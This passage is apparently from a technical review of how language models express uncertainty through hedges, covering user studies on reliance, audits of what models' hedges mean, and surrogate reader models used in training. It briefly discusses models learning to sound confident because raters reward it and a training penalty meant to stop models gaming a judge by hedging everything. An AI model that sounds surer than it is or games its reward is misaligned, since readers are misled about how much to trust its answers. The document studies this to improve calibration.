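They added a hedge when $H$ exceeded 1.34, which is about as uncertain as an even split among four pieces. They chose this cutoff so that hedges would be about as common as errors over the full set of recordings.

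The Worker had placed the right piece only 36% of the time in the part of the game that the study used. Participants responded as follows:

| Version | How confident it sounds | Perceived chance of being right | Rating gap, right minus wrong | Accept right moves | Accept wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | 77.6% | −0.1 | 79% | 78% |
| Described | 85.7 | 67.3% | 16.8 | 79% | 57% |
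| Hedged | 58.5 | 56.1% | 27.7 | 74% | 36% |
| Self-hedged | 56.6 | 61.5% | 8.8 | 60% | 50% |
| Visible board | 83.3 | 53.7% | 26.6 | 65% | 30% |

The rating gap is the average perceived chance for right placements minus the average for wrong ones. With the generic message, the gap was zero, so people could not tell right placements from wrong ones.

Both hedged versions sounded about equally unsure, at 58.5 and 56.6, so people evidently noticed the hedges and understood them as doubt. Yet the rating gap was 27.7 points when the researchers used the answer key to decide where to hedge and 8.8 points when they used the model's uncertainty. They hedged 36 wrong placements and no right ones using the answer key, compared with 29 wrong and 13 right using the model's uncertainty.

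That second record, with 69% of hedges on errors, is only slightly better than hedging at random, because 64% of all the placements in the study were wrong. On these placements, the probability that GPT-4.1 had given to the piece it chose had an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. Over the full set of recordings, the AUROC was 0.65.

Misplaced hedges led people to accept fewer correct placements. When the model's uncertainty flagged a correct placement, people saw a 59% chance that it was right, compared with 82% for the same placements without a hedge, and accepted it 49% of the time instead of 87%. When the model's uncertainty missed an error, people accepted the error slightly more often than when the conversation had no hedges at all (62% against 56%). This difference may be chance, but it would be expected if people who have seen some hedges take a missing one as reassurance.

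The description of the piece helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones more than the hedges did. On its own, it raised the rating gap from zero to 16.8 points, because participants could compare it with what the Helper had asked for. Adding perfectly placed hedges significantly reduced accepted errors, but the further 10.9-point increase in the gap was not statistically significant. When hedges were placed according to the model's uncertainty, the gap was 8 points smaller than with the description alone, a difference that was also not significant. Poelitz and colleagues write that such hedges can do more harm than good, but the experiment better supports the weaker conclusion that they did not help.

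A rough count makes the trade-off concrete. Per 100 placements, 64 of them wrong, people would make these mistakes:

| Version | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves not accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| Described | 37 | 8 | 44 |
| Hedged | 23 | 9 | 33 |
| Self-hedged | 32 | 14 | 46 |
| Visible board | 19 | 13 | 32 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally serious. If accepting an error ruins the puzzle, while asking a needless question takes five seconds, the self-hedged version is better than the description alone.

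Since a deployed model has no answer key, the "Hedged" version shows roughly what well-chosen hedges could achieve. Its readers were still badly calibrated, giving the placements an average 56% chance of being right when 36% were. The participants also judged recordings, so they couldn't question the Worker. In a live game, a question might have brought a useful reply or another mistake.

### Repeated use

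Someone who uses a model every day can learn from its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three new groups of 25 people, who each played 50 rounds with Marvin and saw their result after every round. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

In the first group, Marvin always sounded certain when right and doubtful when wrong. After about 20 rounds, people relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the doubtful ones, and over the whole game they made the right choice 97% of the time. Readers can therefore learn what a system's hedges mean, at least when there are only two levels, the hedges are never misleading and feedback is immediate. Most chatbot users get feedback late or not at all.

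For the other two groups, Marvin used the wrong tone five times in the first 20 rounds and was then perfectly reliable:

| Marvin's early mistakes | Right choices during those rounds | Right choices afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded certain of wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Sounded doubtful of right answers | 66% | 98% |

People recovered fully from the misplaced doubt but not from the misplaced certainty. After the confident errors, they also relied on doubtful answers slightly more often (9% of the time, against 3% in the control setting), even though every doubtful answer in the game was wrong. Some of them may have stopped taking "I'm not sure" at face value after finding that "I'm sure" was unreliable.

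The experiment measured choices and scores over only 30 more rounds of the same game, though researchers often cite it as showing a lasting loss of trust. The groups were also small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying. The asymmetry is still large enough to take seriously. If it holds in ordinary use, a developer who can't calibrate a model exactly should prefer one that hedges slightly too much, particularly with new users.

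In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Most participants saw some sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust again.

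Among people who saw a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer turned out to be right and fell by 1.42 when it turned out to be wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more after a high-confidence signal (0.57) than after a low-confidence one (0.41). Part of this difference may be because people who start with more trust have more of it to lose. Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer made a detectable difference to their trust.

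### Other languages

Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Everyone answered 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language, so the researchers could compare each person's responses across the two. As in Zhou and colleagues' first game, participants saw only the opening words of an answer. The table shows how often they relied on strongly worded answers, and how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in a separate test.

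| Language | People relied on strong wording | GPT-4o was wrong with strong wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The last column is the product of the first two, which Rathi and colleagues call the risk of over-reliance. That name is questionable for GPT-4o, because someone who relied on all its strongly worded English answers would be right 89% of the time, which is good enough for many purposes. The name suits Llama 3.1 8B much better, since 70% of its strongly worded Japanese answers were wrong.

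The more useful finding for training is that the same bilingual speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in the same strength category in English. Hedging is a normal part of polite Japanese, so a reader has less reason to take a hedge as real doubt. Native speakers and other fluent annotators had sorted the phrases by strength, and phrases with the same literal meaning could differ in strength across languages. They rated the common Japanese phrase for "I think it's X" as weak but its French and German counterparts as moderate. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but readers discounted the Japanese hedges enough to cancel out the benefit.

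### What people think "confidence" measures

Before their experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. They showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine, with confidence labels or percentages attached. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they had different ideas of what the figure meant. Suppose a chatbot gives an answer containing 20 factual claims and marks it "85% confident". The interviewees' interpretations would lead to quite different expectations:

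| What the reader thinks 85% means | What the reader would expect |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is correct | Probably no errors, but perhaps a serious one |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | About three false claims |
| The share of the answer that comes from its source | About three claims with no support in the source |
| The system has already checked the answer | No need to check again |

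Several people switched interpretations during a single interview. Interviews with eight young people can't show how common each interpretation is. The last one is the most dangerous, because readers take a warning that one answer in seven is wrong as a reason not to check.

Warren and colleagues' separate survey of 1,000 American AI users suggests that people want to hear about uncertainty but rarely ask for it. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, much less common than looking for more information online or reading the chatbot's sources. Most readers would therefore not see hedges that appear only on request.

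### When probability, trust and action diverge

Readers can think an answer sounds confident without believing it. In the puzzle study, people who could see the board rated the Worker's messages 83 out of 100 for confidence but gave its placements only a 54% chance of being right. Asking readers how confident a model sounds is therefore a poor substitute for asking how likely they think its answer is to be right, especially when they have evidence of their own.

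Confidence signals had little effect in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Before learning whether the answers were right, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. Steyvers and colleagues found much stronger effects, perhaps because their hedges opened the answer and each person saw many examples to compare. Warren and colleagues showed each person only one example, often with the signal in small type below the answer. Neither result is a reliable guide to how people would respond to a different layout.

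People can also change what they do without changing their opinion of the model. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that showed an answer's uncertainty at different levels of detail. People's confidence in the model's answers was largely the same with each display. But those who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens (words or parts of words) agreed with the model more often and were more confident in their own final answers than those who saw it marked on the relations in the answer.

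The overall rate at which people accept a model's answers can hide whether its hedges are useful. In the puzzle study, people accepted 51% of all moves when the researchers used the answer key to decide which moves to hedge, and 54% when they used the model's uncertainty. Only the hedges based on the answer key helped people tell right moves from wrong ones.

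## What language models' hedges mean before special training

Before training a model to hedge better, a developer should measure what its hedges convey now, to know which words need correcting and whether the training helped. This audit collects four figures for each hedge. Here they are for "likely", with invented values:

| Figure for "likely" | How to get it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number the model gives when asked what the word means | Ask the model | 80% |
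| Model's confidence when it writes the word | Sample its answers repeatedly | 92% |
| Share of those claims that are true | Check them | 65% |
| Probability readers infer | Ask people | 73% |

Readers take the word to mean 73%, but the model is right only 65% of the time when it uses it, so they trust it 8 points too much. The model's own definition of the word, 80%, doesn't affect this error, because a model can define a word sensibly and then use it differently. The definition is still worth collecting because it helps show whether the model misunderstands the word or understands it but misapplies it.

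### What number a model gives to a word

In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) put 17 probability phrases into sentences and asked several models to give a probability for each. One prompt gave the statement "They will probably launch before us" and asked the model for the probability that they would. The human figures used for comparison came from an online survey of 123 people.

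GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's for 11 phrases and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "little chance" and "we doubt". It matched the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". The study later appeared in *npj Complexity*. Ballon, in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from the researchers' institute, gives the number of phrases that differed as 13 of 17. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, illustrates the gap with a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%.

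Petridis and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in August 2026. They tested 19 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 words shown without a sentence. Each model gave a number for each word ten times, and the researchers compared the averages with those of Mosteller and Youtz. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and almost exactly matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated the other words somewhat higher than people do, and the largest gap was for "possible" (about 51% for models and 37% for people).

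Pairs of opposite words show roughly how large this upward shift is. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" sum to 85 and the models' averages to about 96, so the models are about 5 points higher per word. The same calculation gives about 4 points for "probable" and "improbable", and about 1 point for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The shift may be slightly larger for negative words, but Petridis and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive.

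### Why the two studies sound so different

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a divergence. GPT-3.5's median for "probable" was only 5 points from the human median, but the difference was statistically significant, so it counted as one of the 11 divergences. Petridis and colleagues also found a significant upward shift, but they emphasized how close the two curves were.

Models also differ from one another, and newer ones do not always read hedges more like people do. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 matched human readings better than the more capable GPT-4.

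The prompts may matter more. Tang and colleagues asked for the model's own estimate of an event's probability, so the answer can depend on the event as well as the hedge. For example, one of their sentences used a hedge to say that a museum gets crowded on weekends. A model that would give this a high probability without the hedge might also do so with almost any hedge. Prompting with a word alone avoids this problem, but the question is odd because "unlikely" by itself doesn't describe any event. When Petridis and colleagues also asked for an explanation, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale for "impossible". Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often the text of the prompt would occur.

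The size of the gap also depends on the choice of human baseline. The median for "likely" was 70 in the survey that Tang and colleagues used and 75 in Kucharski's 2026 quiz, so using the newer figure would cut GPT-4's gap from 15 points to 10. In the quiz, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 92 instead of 85, which would cut the shift that Petridis and colleagues found for this pair from about 5 points per word to 2. Pooling studies doesn't produce a neutral baseline either. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies into one table, which puts "unlikely" at 19.8% and "very likely" at 85.3%, but it weights the studies partly by their prominence. A developer is better off asking the people who will use the model what probability they take each hedge to mean.

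Two further results from Tang and colleagues show how easily the sentences can affect the numbers. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, and GPT-3.5's by 65, possibly because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which implies a higher probability. The GPT models' answers also varied less in sentences about "he" or "she" than in neutral ones, and Ballon attributes this to the pronouns. But in the 2024 version of the study, the sentences with pronouns described personal habits, such as taking the bus to work, while the neutral ones covered topics such as film festivals and airfields, so the change of topic could also explain the difference.

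If a model really used "likely" only for claims it considered 80% probable, readers who took the word to mean 65% would trust those claims too little. The gap in definitions therefore does not show that models sound overconfident.

### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's definitions agree with its choice of words. They gave the model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they asked what probability the phrase represented. If the model turns 43 into "about even" and "about even" into 50, the error is 7 points. They ran this test 150 times on each model.

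Two baselines help to interpret the average error. A model that ignores the input and always ends at 50 is off by 25 points on average. And a model that only ever ends at $k$ different numbers can't avoid some error. At best, each number covers a band of width $100/k$, and the average distance from the middle of a band is a quarter of its width:

$$\text{smallest possible average error} = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

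| Model | Different numbers it ended at | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

The best models' final numbers were only a few points off their inputs. Four small models, including the last two in the table, did worse than if they had always answered 50. To check for any link between input and output, the researchers shuffled each model's final numbers among its inputs 5,000 times. GPT-5.4 nano's real pairing was significantly better than the shuffled ones, but Mistral 7B's was not. Gemma 4 8B's wording was unusually erratic. Given the same number five times, it produced about three different phrases on average.

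The round trip is an easy way to rule out models without a stable vocabulary, but passing it doesn't show whether readers would interpret the hedges as the model does. A model that wrote "likely" for 20% and then read "likely" as 20% would have no error.

### Choosing a word for a known probability

A stricter test compares the model's word with an outside standard. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models the output of an imaginary forecasting system, such as 100 estimates of the risk of a flood, scattered around one value. The models chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven terms for how certain the forecast was. The calibration score, from 0 to 1, measured whether stronger terms went with higher values, with a deduction for terms the model never used.

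GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always chose the same term for the same estimates. Qwen3 32B was second with 0.78. GPT-5.4's terms were off by 8 points on average when compared with published ranges, including the IPCC's. Most of the other models, nearly all of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the likelihood. GPT-5.4 seems to improve on GPT-4, which Tang and colleagues tested on a similar task with 20 measurements of height. GPT-4 beat random guessing but often kept the same phrase when the probability changed.

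No model scored above 0.40 on the certainty of the forecast, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose middle terms such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how widely the estimates were spread. Scores did not improve when the prompt stated the central value and a measure of how concentrated the estimates were. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble putting the numbers into words rather than working them out.

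That conclusion is better supported for likelihood than for certainty, where it isn't clear what the right answer was. For an event with a probability of about 55%, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged from less than 2 points to about 7. Someone could reasonably call all of those forecasts "highly certain", and nothing in the prompt explained which of them should be called "completely uncertain". GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers scored the answers against the variance of the forecast instead. Even so, a developer who wants a model to state likelihood and analytic confidence separately, as ICD 203 requires of analysts, shouldn't assume it can already state analytic confidence.

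### Whether wording follows the model's own confidence

In all these tests, the researchers supplied the word or the probability. When a model answers a factual question, it has to both estimate its confidence and choose a word for it. Yona and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the faithfulness score defined earlier, which is 1 minus the average gap between the confidence an answer conveys and the model's intrinsic confidence.

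A plain average of that score flatters models on easy questions. If a model never hedges, its answers convey about 100% confidence, so its faithfulness equals its intrinsic confidence. A model that is 90% sure on average would score 0.9 without having expressed any doubt. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted answers into ten equal bands of intrinsic confidence and gave each band the same weight. They called the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG:

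$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10} \bigl(\text{average faithfulness in band } b\bigr)$$

With this scoring, a model that never hedges gets 0.5. The five Gemini and GPT models tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt because none produced any hedges. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and works, but most scores stayed below 0.6.

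Yona and colleagues treat a cMFG of 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores the model's confidence. But a model that said every answer had a 50% chance of being right would misstate its confidence by 25 points on average and score 0.75, higher than any model they tested. So a cMFG of 0.7 doesn't prove that a model's hedges carry information. The correlation between wording and confidence is better evidence, and it was weak even in two of the best-scoring cases. Researchers still use cMFG, though those models are now obsolete.

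### The same hedge at different levels of confidence

Because cMFG relies on human readings of each hedge, a model that used hedges consistently but in its own way would score poorly. Such a model would be fairly easy to fix, since a developer could translate its hedges into ones that readers understand. Liu and Cohan looked for this consistency in 13 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge their answers, using at most one hedge per sentence, and estimated the confidence behind each sentence by repeated sampling. They then averaged each model's confidence over all its sentences with a given hedge, and took the result as the confidence that the hedge expresses for that model.

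The table shows these averages for Qwen3 32B on four tasks:

| Hedge | Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | Obscure people and works (PopQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | School science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 58% | 66% | 67% | 96% |
| "likely" | 57% | 63% | 66% | 96% |
| "apparently" | 60% | 56% | 56% | 93% |
| "might" | 61% | 55% | 46% | 86% |
| "possibly" | 50% | 50% | 24% | 86% |

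The model's confidence was much higher when it said "possibly" in science than when it said "probably" on hard factual questions. Readers take "likely" to mean about 73%, so they would overestimate the model's confidence in its "likely" answers by 16 points on the factual questions and underestimate it by 23 points in science.

The model could follow the same rule on every task and still produce these differences. For example, if it writes "likely" whenever its confidence is between 50% and 100%, most of those answers will be near the bottom of the range on hard questions and near the top on easy ones, so the average will change even though the rule doesn't. The results partly fit this explanation, because for seven of the 13 models, the confidence behind a hedge had a correlation above 0.6 with accuracy on the task. Whatever the cause, a reader who doesn't know how hard a question is for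 the model can't tell how much confidence a hedge expresses. But if the cause is a wide range, using more hedges, each for a narrower range, would reduce the problem.

Liu and Cohan measured how well the averages predict the model's confidence in new sentences. If "likely" averages 63% and the model is 80% sure of a new "likely" sentence, the error is 17 points. They also measured the spread among a model's hedges within one task, by dividing the standard deviation of the averages by their mean. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between tasks, which is 1 if the hedges are in the same order of confidence in both tasks and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Six of the 13 models show the range of results:

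| Model | Error, same task | Error, different task | Spread among hedges | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
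| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

All 13 models had larger errors on a different task. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points. A developer who audits a model only on trivia could therefore badly misjudge what its hedges mean in medical answers.

The spread among hedges ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. If a model's hedges average 80% confidence, a spread of 0.08 is a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so "possibly" and "almost certainly" can't be far apart. Larger models generally used each hedge more consistently across tasks, but their hedges also tended to be closer together. Liu and Cohan reject the explanation that the models' confidence varied too little, because it generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. But a few extreme answers could produce that range. If a model is sure of nearly all its science answers, even well-chosen hedges could have high average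 confidence.

The order of the hedges was less stable when Liu and Cohan removed unhedged sentences, having first counted the absence of a hedge as a hedge. The rank correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, and the median dropped from 0.77 to 0.39. With unhedged sentences included, the correlation had been at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models.

One reliable item can raise a rank correlation a lot. If five hedges are in random order in each task, the average correlation is zero. Adding a sixth item that always ranks highest raises it to 0.43:

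$$1-\frac{6\,\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 20}{6\times 35} \approx 0.43$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $d$ is the difference between an item's ranks in the two tasks, and 20 is the average sum of $d^2$ when five items are ranked at random. Much of the apparent order therefore came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

This may help explain a more encouraging result from *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which compared three ways to estimate confidence across 80 models. Confidence inferred from an answer's wording was better calibrated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, than stated percentages or the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. Wording can predict errors even if a model doesn't consistently distinguish "likely" from "possibly", as long as it hedges more when it is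 more likely to be wrong.

### Running the audit

The prompt strongly affects the results. With an ordinary prompt, the models that Yona and colleagues tested never hedged. Liu and Cohan told theirs to provide "only your hedged answer", and Qwen3 32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, although its confidence was 100%. Such an instruction probably makes models hedge answers that don't need it, which raises the average confidence behind each hedge and brings the averages closer together. Another prompt, which told models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty, brought the averages even closer in all four models tested. An audit should therefore use the same system prompt and kinds of question that the model will be given in use.

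The audit also needs enough examples of each hedge. Liu and Cohan included hedges that appeared at least ten times, and raising the minimum to 100 did not change their main findings. If confidence varies by about 17 points between sentences with the same hedge, as it did for Qwen3 32B on PopQA, the average over ten sentences has a standard error of about 5 points. Ten sentences are therefore enough for a rough estimate of confidence, but not of accuracy. If a hedge's claims are true 70% of the time, accuracy measured on ten claims has a standard error of about 14 points, which falls to about 3 with 200 claims.

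The developer should keep results separate for each task and for unhedged sentences. They should also check the wording against the model's accuracy, not only its confidence, since wording that matches an overconfident model's confidence still misleads readers.

### Why models word answers as they do

Some explanations concern the text that models learn from. Kejriwal suggests that models may average over conflicting uses of a word. This could explain why they give a steady number for a word that people interpret differently. But an average should fall in the middle of human usage, and the models' numbers are mostly above the human average. Averaging would explain these higher numbers only if people use the words for higher probabilities in writing than they report in surveys. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that models also inherit bad habits from poorly calibrated writers.

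Another explanation is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, and that models therefore learn to sound sure.

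The mechanism is plausible, and even a mild preference would be enough to set it off. Suppose that raters see two answers that differ only in a hedge and choose the unhedged one 60% of the time. A standard reward model turns this into a fixed bonus for leaving out the hedge:

$$r_{\text{unhedged}} - r_{\text{hedged}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

If raters can't tell which answers are wrong, they reward unhedged wording in right and wrong answers alike, so the language model gets a higher reward by dropping hedges everywhere.

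But *The Polite Liar* argues this without measuring how often raters behave this way. The absence of hedges in the 2024 tests fits the argument, but those models had also learned from example answers and received a prompt that asked for one succinct sentence. A better test would compare the same model before and after preference training, using the same questions and prompt. Liu and Cohan studied only models that had already received this training, and left its effect to future work. A developer with access to the reward model can check more quickly by scoring the same answers with and without a hedge, separately for right and wrong answers.

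Some developers penalize hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows a number of vague phrases that depends on the description's length. Each extra phrase multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five reduce it to about 61% of its original value. The penalty is meant to keep the model from gaming the judge by hedging everything, which is a reasonable concern, but it depends on the number of hedges, not on whether the hedged claims were doubtful. A proper scoring rule would discourage needless hedges without punishing justified ones.

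A bias against hedging would explain why models omit hedges, but not why Qwen3 32B hedged about carbon dioxide when prompted to express uncertainty. Liu and Cohan found that the largest mismatches between wording and confidence came from hedges on answers in which the model had fairly high confidence. Removing the penalty on hedges would probably make them more common, but the model would still have to learn which answers need them.

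## Building a model of the reader

Every method of training a model to hedge must score sentences by the probability readers would infer from them. A training run produces far more sentences than people could rate, so a developer has people rate a sample and uses a surrogate reader to predict how they would rate the rest. The surrogate can be a hedge lexicon, a small predictor trained on ratings, or a large language model acting as a judge.

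Any errors in the surrogate pass into the trained model. If the surrogate maps "likely" to 80% but real readers take it to mean 73%, the trained model will learn to write "likely" for claims that are true 80% of the time, and readers will underestimate the probability of those claims by 7 percentage points.

### Looking up the hedge

A lexicon takes almost no effort to use, and anyone can check its entries. The table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* covers 115 phrases, averaging 336 ratings each. It also includes first-person phrases that most surveys leave out. "I think it's" has a value of 63%, but "I think" at the end of a sentence ("It's Paris, I think") has a value of only 52%. These entries probably come from a study that used a seven-point confidence scale, which the table rescales to 0–100%, so they may differ from the probabilities readers would have given.

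When a sentence contains several hedges, the paper averages their values, because earlier research found that listeners tend to do so. Some entries in the table suggest that this rule can fail. "Not certain" is listed at 40% and "could be" at 47%, which average to about 44%, but the whole phrase "I'm not certain, but it could be" is listed at 56%, higher than either part. The ratings come from different studies, which may explain some of the gap. A lexicon also doesn't account for base rates, severity or length, all of which change how people read a hedge.

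*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its lexicon from a meta-analysis of 35 expressions. The lexicon determines which hedge goes with which confidence level and also sets the scale for the judge that scores the result. An error in it would therefore affect the wording and the score equally, so only a test on people would reveal it.

Some tables that look like lexicons reflect a model's accuracy rather than how readers interpret its hedges. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* also fits a second table to GPT-4o's answers, choosing values that best predict whether an answer containing each phrase is correct. On school science questions, this table puts "almost certain" at 68%, "very likely" at 36% and "likely" at zero, though no reader takes "likely" to mean zero. The table may help someone predict GPT-4o's errors, but it would be useless as a surrogate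 reader. Its values are chosen to match the model's accuracy, so the model would look well calibrated whatever words it used.

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, report a comparison that could lead to the same mistake. They had models answer questions and pick a phrase to express their confidence. GPT-4o's calibration error on science questions was 0.20 when the phrases and their meanings came from a survey of 123 people, and 0.11 when GPT-4o had proposed them itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that letting the model rely on its own understanding of the phrases works better. But the lower error applies to readers only if they share GPT-4o's definitions, which the experiment didn't test.

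### Training a small predictor

A predictor that takes the whole sentence as input can learn from word order and combinations of hedges. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, September 2025) introduced such a predictor and a dataset for it.

The researchers began with 200 factual questions and their correct answers. Four large models, including GPT-5, each wrote ten sentences per question at each of five levels: high, moderate, low and lowest confidence, and complete uncertainty, where the model declines to answer. The researchers then drew 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 sentences at random.

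Paid online workers then rated how confident each sentence sounded, from 0 to 100. Each sentence received five ratings, for a total of 50,000. Every batch of 100 sentences included five extra sentences that experts had already rated. The researchers rejected a worker's whole batch if at least three of the worker's ratings for these extra sentences were far from the experts' average.

Some workers who passed this check still ignored instructions, for example by giving 100 to a refusal that should have received 0. The researchers identified workers who always gave refusals a 0, and used their ratings to calculate a mean and standard deviation for each of the five levels. They then discarded every rating, from any worker, that was more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level. This left 12,762 ratings. They kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings, and used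 each sentence's average rating as its correct answer.

The predictor is a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, with an added layer that outputs a single number. Tao and colleagues trained one version on sentences left with fewer than three ratings, and another on model-written sentences labelled only by level (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100). They tested both on the 1,622 sentences and compared them with GPT-5. The typical error below is the root mean squared error.

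| Predictor | Mean squared error | Typical error | Time to score a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained on human ratings | 50.7 | 7 points | 1.3 seconds |
| Small, trained on level labels | 85.2 | 9 points | 1.3 seconds |
| GPT-5, short prompt | 183.2 | 14 points | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5, decisiveness prompt | 278.4 | 17 points | 11 minutes |

Speed alone is a strong argument for a small predictor, since training may run it millions of times. Its lead in accuracy is less certain because it had learned from the same pool of workers, while GPT-5 had to infer how they used the scale. The workers had also seen examples that GPT-5 was not given, including a sentence with "I believe" rated 60 and one with "It might have been" rated 30.

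The decisiveness prompt, from Yona and colleagues, even contradicts those examples. It scores an "I think" answer at 80% and a refusal at 100%, on the grounds that a refusal makes no claim that could be wrong. The test set contained 11 refusals. If GPT-5 gave each one 100 and the workers' average was near 0, those 11 sentences alone would add about 68 to GPT-5's mean squared error. A fairer comparison would give GPT-5 the workers' instructions and a few dozen rated sentences.

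### What the ratings leave out

The filter that removed careless ratings also removed real disagreement. If ratings followed a bell curve around the mean for their level, about 68% would fall within one standard deviation. Only 26% did, so the workers as a whole rated sentences very differently from the selected workers who set the limits. Some of the discarded ratings were mistakes, but others must have come from people who read "I believe" as stronger or weaker than the selected workers did, and a model of the reader should represent them.

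The filter also made the test easier. Every remaining average lies within one standard deviation of the mean for its level, so a predictor that only recognized the level would be fairly close. The moderate and low levels account for 87% of the test sentences, and only 64 sentences express high confidence, which is too few to show how well the predictor handles the unhedged answers that models write most often.

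Tao and colleagues acknowledge that an average is a poor target when readers disagree. They note that 30% and 70% could both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". They suggest predicting a distribution instead, but consider this difficult when the wording varies.

The workers also rated tone, and were told to ignore whether the answer was correct. The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues showed that tone ratings are a poor substitute for readers' estimates of how likely an answer is to be right. For the messages that described the chosen piece, a predictor trained on tone would have overstated readers' trust by about 18 points. A developer could avoid this by asking raters how likely the answer is to be correct, and by leaving out examples that tell them what "I believe" should mean.

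### Using a large model as the judge

A large model needs no training data and can take account of a whole paragraph. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses three small open models as a panel. Each model rates an answer three times, using a prompt that includes human ratings of common hedges. On the sentences from Tao and colleagues, the panel's scores correlated at 0.85 with the human averages. This shows that the panel ranks sentences much as people do, but the correlation would be the same if every score were 15 points too high.

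The prompt also tells the models to score any sentence without a hedge close to 100. People in the puzzle study gave the Worker's unhedged messages a 78% chance of being right, even though such messages may sound almost certain. Instructions like this use the developer's guess in place of evidence about how readers interpret a sentence.

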